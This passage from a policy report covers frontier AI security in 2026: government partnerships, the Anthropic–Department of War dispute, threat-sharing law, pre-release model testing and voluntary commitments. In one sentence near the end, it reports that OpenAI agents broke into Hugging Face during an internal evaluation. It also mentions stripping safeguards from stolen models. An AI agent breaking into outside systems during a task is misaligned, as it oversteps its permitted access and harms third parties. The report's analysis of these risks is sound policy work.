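A subsidy can easily pay for security that a company would have bought anyway, because officials can't see how much the company thinks a theft would cost it. Shared facilities reduce this problem because no developer would build an SL5 site for itself. Gekker and colleagues would start with the Energy Department's laboratories, which already protect nuclear secrets. Purchasing rules cost less but work only on companies that want the government's business enough to follow them.

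Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, adds that incentives should be large enough to change companies' behavior and go only to companies that meet a set standard. Clinton would give grants to smaller firms, which lack money more than will. The alliance represents industry and wants new rules to expire unless they pass a cost-benefit test, so its preference for rewards over penalties is expected, but the point about small firms holds regardless of the group's interests.

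The arrangement would also need sustained funding. Gekker and colleagues note that American public-private partnerships often run for more than twenty years, but Congress funds most agencies one year at a time. A company that moved its training into a government facility would therefore depend on several future budgets and at least one new administration.

### The risks of close ties

An agency that needs a company's cooperation may go easy on it. CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the center's findings could stop cooperating. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, possibly through a joint board of government and industry, to keep either side from dominating. Developers on such a board would help judge themselves, so the board would need to include outside members and publish its decisions. Companies that sell security can also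 shape policy to their own advantage. Irregular, whose staff helped write the agenda, acknowledges in the disclosure statement that public-private partnerships could expand its market. RAND gave that disclosure to the paper's reviewers and asked them to look for bias, a sensible precaution that policymakers could copy.

Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, still proposes treating the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. This would protect the weights but also hide mistakes from outside researchers, who find many of the flaws in ordinary software. CSET adds that excessive secrecy could breed mistrust abroad. It would be better to classify the weights and the details of defenses, and publish test results and failures in a form that doesn't help attackers.

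Close ties could also concentrate power. A few companies and officials would share control of systems that can carry out cyberattacks or plan military operations, and the people best placed to object might need a security clearance to learn what was happening. Belfield argues that a project run jointly with allies would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a single government or by large technology companies. Adding participants can add checks, but only if some of them can block decisions.

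Smaller developers might be shut out, since secure sites and clearances are expensive. The usual answer is to regulate only models above a threshold. Belfield would apply rules only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated. This protects most small companies, but a duty to keep weights secret would still forbid any developer, however small, to publish the weights of a model above the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is, which a count of computing operations indicates only roughly.

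The remaining worry is that the government could use its power over a company to force it to comply. This became an active question in 2026.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

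That fall, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat it as essential to national security.

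Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

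Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under a defense procurement statute. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department deployed it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. The majority also held that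 the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

The appeals court's ruling leaves the second designation in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so because it has overturned panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

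The department had a real concern. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason for a security designation, because every developer can change the next version of its model, and the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

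The dispute concerned how the military could use Claude, not how well Anthropic protected it, so it is only indirect evidence about cooperation on security. It also did not end all cooperation, since Judge Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and Michael replied a day later that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A developer may therefore find one department friendly and another hostile, and cannot be sure which will see what it discloses.

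This matters because a company has to reveal its weaknesses to cooperate on security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A rival that sees this might reasonably tell the government as little as possible. Michael also now sits on the SI Force, so Anthropic's incident reports go to a body that includes the official who argued for excluding it. Legal protection for shared information would help, and so would a rule that keeps such reports away from the officials who award contracts and choose suppliers.

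## Sharing information about threats and weaknesses

A company that finds an intruder in its network can warn other likely targets, and so can an agency that has been watching the intruder abroad. Companies and agencies share these warnings with each other, and companies also share them among themselves. No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to take part in any of these exchanges.

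### From agencies to companies

Agencies can give a developer the technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses and malicious files an attacker uses, or warn it that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit its staff. These warnings come from the FBI, CISA and the NSA's AI Security Center, which the NSA's website now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA is also working with AI companies to counter foreign spying.

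Classification is the main obstacle to sharing. An agency can often remove the source from a report and pass on only an address to block. But if several developers block the address on the same day, the attacker may realize that someone is watching and switch to another one. The agency would then lose track of the attacker, so it has a reason to delay sharing the address, while the companies would rather have it at once.

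Shortages of staff and money also limit what agencies share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said that CISA now sends fewer alerts and that NIST adds context to only some of the software flaws it lists. He attributed this to lower federal cybersecurity spending (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). CISA was also not part of the SI Force when President Trump announced it (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026).

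### From companies to agencies

Developers know things that agencies cannot easily learn elsewhere, including who is attacking their networks, how criminals use their models, and which software flaws the models have found. They can report crimes to the FBI, attacks to CISA, and dangerous model capabilities to CAISSI. CSET suggests that CAISSI could pass sensitive reports to other agencies. For example, if an outside tester found that a model had become much better at hacking, CAISSI would tell the Department of Homeland Security.

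CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can report attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It has checklists of what to include and describes how CISA will analyze the information and pass it on. Companies use the playbook voluntarily and in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how often they do.

Companies have several reasons not to report threats and weaknesses. A report may reveal trade secrets, such as the layout of a training cluster, and customers might use it as evidence in a lawsuit. CSET adds that companies may hide new capabilities from competitors and hesitate to report harmful incidents that would hurt their reputations. Since the Anthropic dispute, they may also fear that one government department will use what they told another.

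### Among companies

Companies mostly share signs of attacks and misuse. For example, Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attackers, according to CSET. The main body for wider exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, which CSET described as an industry association of six leading AI companies. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. CSET suggested that the Forum could also act as a single point of contact for national security agencies.

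Companies have good reason to share information about distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training its own on the model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A rival can spread its questions across several American services so that its traffic on each looks ordinary. The services can detect this more easily if they compare payment details and network addresses. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of distillation through the Forum, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared.

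The antitrust worry is reasonable, because competitors that agree on which customers to cut off can look like a cartel. Companies also have commercial reasons to share little. A description of how a company detects distillation could help a competitor build the same defense without paying for the research or, if it leaked, help those copying the model avoid detection.

### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act does

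The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an intrusion, methods of defeating a security control, and security vulnerabilities. People often call the law CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency.

| Obstacle | What the Act does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Bars suits against companies that share covered information in the way the Act sets out | Customers can still sue over the weak security itself |
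| Antitrust law | Lets competitors exchange covered information for cybersecurity purposes | Fixing prices or dividing markets is still illegal |
| Trade secrets | Preserves their legal protection when a company gives them to the government | Anyone who reads the report still learns what is in it |
| Embarrassment | Exempts reports from public records requests | Reports can leak, and other laws may require disclosure |
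| Use against the company | Limits the government to listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity and certain serious crimes | A company would struggle to prove that an official had misused a report |
| Classification | Tells agencies to set up ways of sharing classified indicators with cleared staff | Agencies still decide what to classify |

The protection against lawsuits generally covers reports to the government only if the company sends them through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA operates. The Act lets the president designate another agency to receive reports, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. A developer that takes its findings straight to the NSA may therefore get less protection than one that goes through CISA, even though the NSA may understand the findings better.

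The Act also predates the problems specific to frontier AI. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, so lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers a list of accounts used for distillation. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could be read to cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. The Act probably wouldn't cover other useful information that has little to do with intrusions, such as a finding that a model can now design a dangerous pathogen.

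### Whether the Act is in force

As of 8 December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. The House introduced a stopgap bill on 8 December that would fund the government through 19 March and extend the Act, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

The Act first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it that November, then let it lapse again briefly at the end of January. In February, Congress renewed it through the end of September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Another stopgap then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

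Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants a renewal of several years and that industry groups have asked Congress to put one in the NDAA. The obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to lead the committee. She has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027.

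The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that the Act's status may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Banks and utilities have established routines and can keep sharing through a short lapse. AI developers are newer to sharing, and their lawyers may advise against setting up a program that could lose its legal protection within weeks.

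### Gold Eagle and the planned AI center

In June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily.

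The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find in large numbers. Suppose three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use. Without coordination, its volunteer maintainers may get three reports on top of hundreds of false alarms. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. Gold reported for CNN that some AI companies have also delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch first.

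The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it and that, according to the administration, it was already receiving reports and setting priorities for patching. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the announcement did not say which AI developers would offer their models or who would see the findings. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but does not order companies to make them, and the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. That omission matters because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

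Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government was promising too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That seems fair, because flaws are getting easier to find but fixing them still takes the time of people who know the software. Gold Eagle does little to protect the developers' weights and training secrets, except when it handles a flaw in software they use.

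The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center could come closer to filling that gap. Industries such as banking already have similar centers, which collect members' reports, remove identifying details and circulate warnings. CSET noted that a bipartisan Senate working group had raised the idea of one for AI, as a fuller link between developers and national security agencies. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Department of Homeland Security the job of creating a center, but described its purpose as sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Such a center might be more useful to companies that use AI, such as power companies, than to those that build it. It would also overlap with Gold Eagle and the Frontier Model Forum, so a developer with an urgent warning would need to know which of the three to contact.

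### The December 2026 cryptography case

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer, that the companies went to the NSA and the Commerce Department's center, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent.

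On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that two AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and, according to the two companies, does not share the weaknesses they found. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that eight technology companies backed the government's call.

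The next day, The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

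In their statement of 5 December, the companies did not mention the request or announce a pause. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause or a narrowing of the research, according to DiMolfetta's article of the same day. It probably did, given two news reports and no clear denial.

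### Who decides

The companies seem to have made the final decision about their research. The NSA has no general power to order a private company to stop mathematical research, and the June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. But a company that wants government business has reason to take an NSA request seriously. The agency is part of the Department of War, which still lists Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

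Disclosure was more of a joint decision. The government announced first, and VandeHei reports that its warning came sooner than the companies had expected. The arrangement left out the people who have to replace the affected systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and that increasingly dire speculation followed. Naming them would have helped attackers decide where to look, but a bank that doesn't know which standards are weak can't tell which systems to replace first.

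The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since a weakness nobody else knows about could help it read foreign communications. Its public call to replace vulnerable systems suggests that it put defense first this time. Outsiders cannot check whether it would do so again, but the intelligence committees could ask in a closed session. A public hearing is less likely to provide an answer. The House Homeland Security Committee scheduled a hearing on AI and encryption, *Not If, But When*, for 10 December, and none of the four listed witnesses was from a frontier developer or the NSA.

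In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues for careful disclosure without slowing research. She welcomes coordination between AI companies and security agencies, and accepts that they may need time to prepare fixes before publishing. But she argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies cite her article in their defense, but neither fact weakens her argument.

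Anthropic withheld the findings that affect current cryptography, but on 30 November it published separate research on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum systems. Goldwasser says the new attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use, so publishing it put few people at risk.

Goldwasser's case against a pause is strongest if foreign researchers are close behind. If American companies are a year ahead, a pause of several months could give banks and agencies time to change their encryption before anyone develops a working attack. She also gives little weight to theft. A company's findings about a weakness are worth stealing, and most developers probably can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. The risk of theft makes the NSA's reported request for a small team easier to defend than its request for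 a pause, because fewer people would have access to the findings while the work continued. The team would still need some cryptographers from outside the companies and the NSA, or it would lose much of the independent scrutiny that Goldwasser wants to protect.

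## Government testing of models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in cryptography while testing their own unreleased models. The federal government also tests unreleased models, under two voluntary arrangements. In the older one, developers sign agreements with CAISSI, a center in the Commerce Department. The newer one was created by section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a leading role in June 2026. Testing under both arrangements measures what a model can do but does not assess how well the company guards it.

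### The Commerce center's agreements

The center signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release, assess them again afterward and do related research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell whether a model lacks a skill or is declining to use it. Testing these versions also shows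 roughly what a thief could do with a stolen model after removing its safeguards.

Some tests can take place in classified facilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group convened by the center. So the results reach officials in several agencies as well as the developer, which decides whether to change its product. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period or duty to delay a release after a bad result.

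The public sees much less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The agencies finished the order's testing framework by early August, but the reports had still not resumed in November, according to the Associated Press. The stated reason for the pause therefore looks weaker than it did in June.

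### Section 3 of the executive order, step by step

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review process in consultation with the Commerce Department and the White House. The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, the process would miss a model that was poor at hacking but able to help someone make a biological weapon. For such a model, the government would have to rely on the Commerce center's tests.

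Publishing the benchmark's tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems, and publishing its threshold could let a developer train a model to score just below it. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that while the benchmark is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard.

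The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Under a strict reading of the order, the director determines only the threshold, but the wording is loose, and Ropes & Gray and others take it to include the decision about each model. On that reading, one official both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on Defense Department contracts, so they would probably be better at catching the NSA's technical mistakes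 than at resisting pressure from the department.

A developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer two days and stay within the order's terms.

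The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, strengthen their defenses before attackers can use the model. Early access is also a commercial advantage, and the order contains no criteria for who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. Such criteria might admit a regional electricity operator because it runs part of the grid, regardless of its ties to the administration.

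Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The administration may have given up little by including it. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing statute or a new one authorized it. The clause limits only how officials may read section 3, so it doesn't restrict the powers that agencies have under other laws.

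### The 90-day draft

Trump had been due to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May, which would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

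A 90-day review would have filled the time between releases for a company that releases a new model every three months. A 30-day review takes up a third of that time but gives testers less time to discover what skilled users can do with a model. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had "lost the war" because the order was otherwise substantially the same. That seems right, since the government still decides which models are covered and has a say in who gets them first.

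### The August framework

The order left the practical terms to a voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went over it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

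The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official replied that the administration need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. McGuire's position is stronger, because rules about how officials handle a company's model, or how a bank applies for early access, would help a hacker very little, and an uninvited smaller developer cannot prepare for a review it knows nothing about. Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August for a public framework and for an explanation of how developers could appeal. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White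 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. It reportedly covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or Musk's SpaceX. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption.

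The exemption makes some sense for theft, since a developer that plans to give its weights away loses much less if they are stolen. It makes less sense for misuse. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open one, so the last chance to act on a bad test result is before release. The best defense of the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so tests of closed models give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, but this defense weakens as the gap narrows. The NSA may not be content with the exemption either. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three weeks after the leaks, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models, without naming the companies taking part.

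### Whether release now requires approval

No law requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a model, but events in the summer of 2026 persuaded observers on the left and right that approval had become necessary in practice.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The order's clause against licensing did not block the controls, because Commerce used a different body of law. Export law is a doubtful fit, however. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the fit strained, since export rules deal with releasing technology to foreigners and a model's future answers do not exist yet. In May 2025 the administration had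 also rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. The government asked it to start with a small group, and officials approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The preview reached about 20 vetted partners before the Commerce Department cleared a wide release on 8 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). OpenAI launched the model fully the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Later that month, Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

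*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Conner, who wrote it, made a similar case in October. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order as creating an involuntary preapproval system in practice. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose after release.

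"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, because a 13-day delay did the company little harm and its compliance doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. Both cases also came before the framework was finished. Since August, outsiders often can't tell whether the NSA cleared a new model, the model fell below the secret threshold, or the company skipped the review. In that respect, the arrangement is worse than an actual license. A licensing law, which some members of Congress have proposed, would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal.

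The summer's events showed that the government has leverage over developers when they want to release a model. It could use that leverage to ask them to protect their model weights better. It may have done so with Anthropic, but "security" in the public accounts could equally mean safeguards against misuse.

### Why a good test result doesn't mean a secure model

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a new model on 1 March. CAISI finds that it offers no useful help with biological or chemical weapons. The NSA finds that it is very good at hacking, but that its safeguards block almost every attempt to misuse this skill. On 30 March officials tell the company that the model has passed every test. The next day, a foreign intelligence service uses a system administrator's stolen password to copy the weights.

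Every test result in this example was correct, but the thieves now have the hacking ability that the NSA measured, and they can retrain the model to remove the safeguards that reassured the officials. Nobody had checked how the administrator logged in, how many people could read the weights, or how much data could leave the network in a day. Two companies with identical models would get the same test results even if one kept its weights on an isolated network and the other kept a copy on an engineer's laptop.

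A capability test helps estimate how much harm the theft of a model would do, while a security inspection helps estimate how likely the theft is. If a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected loss is $2 billion when the chance of theft is 20 percent and $200 million when it is 2 percent, but the capability test results are the same in both cases.

| | Capability test | Security inspection |
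|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do? | Could someone steal or alter the model, or could it get out? |
| What the assessor examines | The model's answers and actions | Networks, logins, staff access, buildings and test environments |
| Typical method | Set hard tasks, often with safeguards removed | Check records, interview staff and attack the defenses |
| What makes the result out of date | Further training, or better ways of using the model | A new employee, supplier, server or software flaw |
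| Who does it now | CAISSI, the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories and private evaluators | Mostly the company itself, sometimes with hired testers or auditors |

Government testing can also find security flaws. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Commerce center had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. This work was useful for protecting users, but it would not have stopped anyone from copying the model.

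Testing just before release also comes too late to address some risks that arise during development. By then the weights may have been on the company's servers for months, where they could be stolen. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own evaluation, so a government review at the end of development would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Government testing can slightly increase the risk of theft. The version without safeguards is the most dangerous one to lose, and each additional person or machine with access to it gives thieves another possible way to steal it. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for the government's access to the model, but not for the developer's own networks. Testers can reduce the risk by working through an interface at the company's site, so that the weights stay where they are. A test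 that depends on secret weapons data may instead have to run in a government facility.

The two kinds of check would work well together. Once a model is found to be covered, the government could ask the company for proof, perhaps from an outside auditor, that it can protect the model from a foreign state. Section 3 does not provide for this.

### How independent the tester needs to be

Even a capability test is useful only if people can trust the result, and CAISSI's reported move toward the White House has made that harder. When the Associated Press asked about the center's staff reporting informally to a White House office, the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, according to the AP story carried by ABC News on 8 November. It said instead that Trump had set up the SI Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

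A month earlier, a White House official had given The Information a fuller explanation for the planned transfer of three of the center's leaders. According to Reuters, the official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. That reason is plausible because many agencies take part in the reviews. All of these sources are anonymous, but the two accounts came from different people and both suggest that the center is moving closer to the White House, so it probably is.

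A testing agency can answer to politicians and still be trustworthy. The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. That agency is part of the Transportation Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Publishing largely protects its results from political pressure, because carmakers and researchers would notice if a result did not fit the data. CAISSI gave up that protection when it stopped publishing, which is arguably a bigger loss than the change in who its leaders report to.

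The White House should have no say in what a test finds, though it can properly decide what to do about a dangerous model. To keep those decisions separate from the findings, the center could settle its test plan before seeing any results, have its technical staff sign the written findings, and send the same text to the company, the White House and the responsible committees of Congress. After a delay, it could publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to attackers. A fixed term for the director would also help, since the director hired in April held the job for only days.

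The center also needs some independence from the companies. Its budget is too small for the staff and computing power it needs to check a large developer's claims, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. Even with more money, the center would depend on the companies' consent unless it had a legal right of access.

Developers need to know that test results won't be used in an unrelated dispute like Anthropic's. A company that fears this might submit its models late or withhold the versions without safeguards, which would make the tests less informative even if nobody altered a finding.

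## Voluntary commitments and outside audits

Federal testers examine what a model can do, which leaves each company to check its own defenses. Leading developers promised the White House in 2023 and again in September 2026 that they would do these checks and related safety work properly. Researchers have had time to score the first set.

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as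 climate change. To protect the weights, they promised cybersecurity for the models, safeguards against insiders, and access only for staff who needed it.

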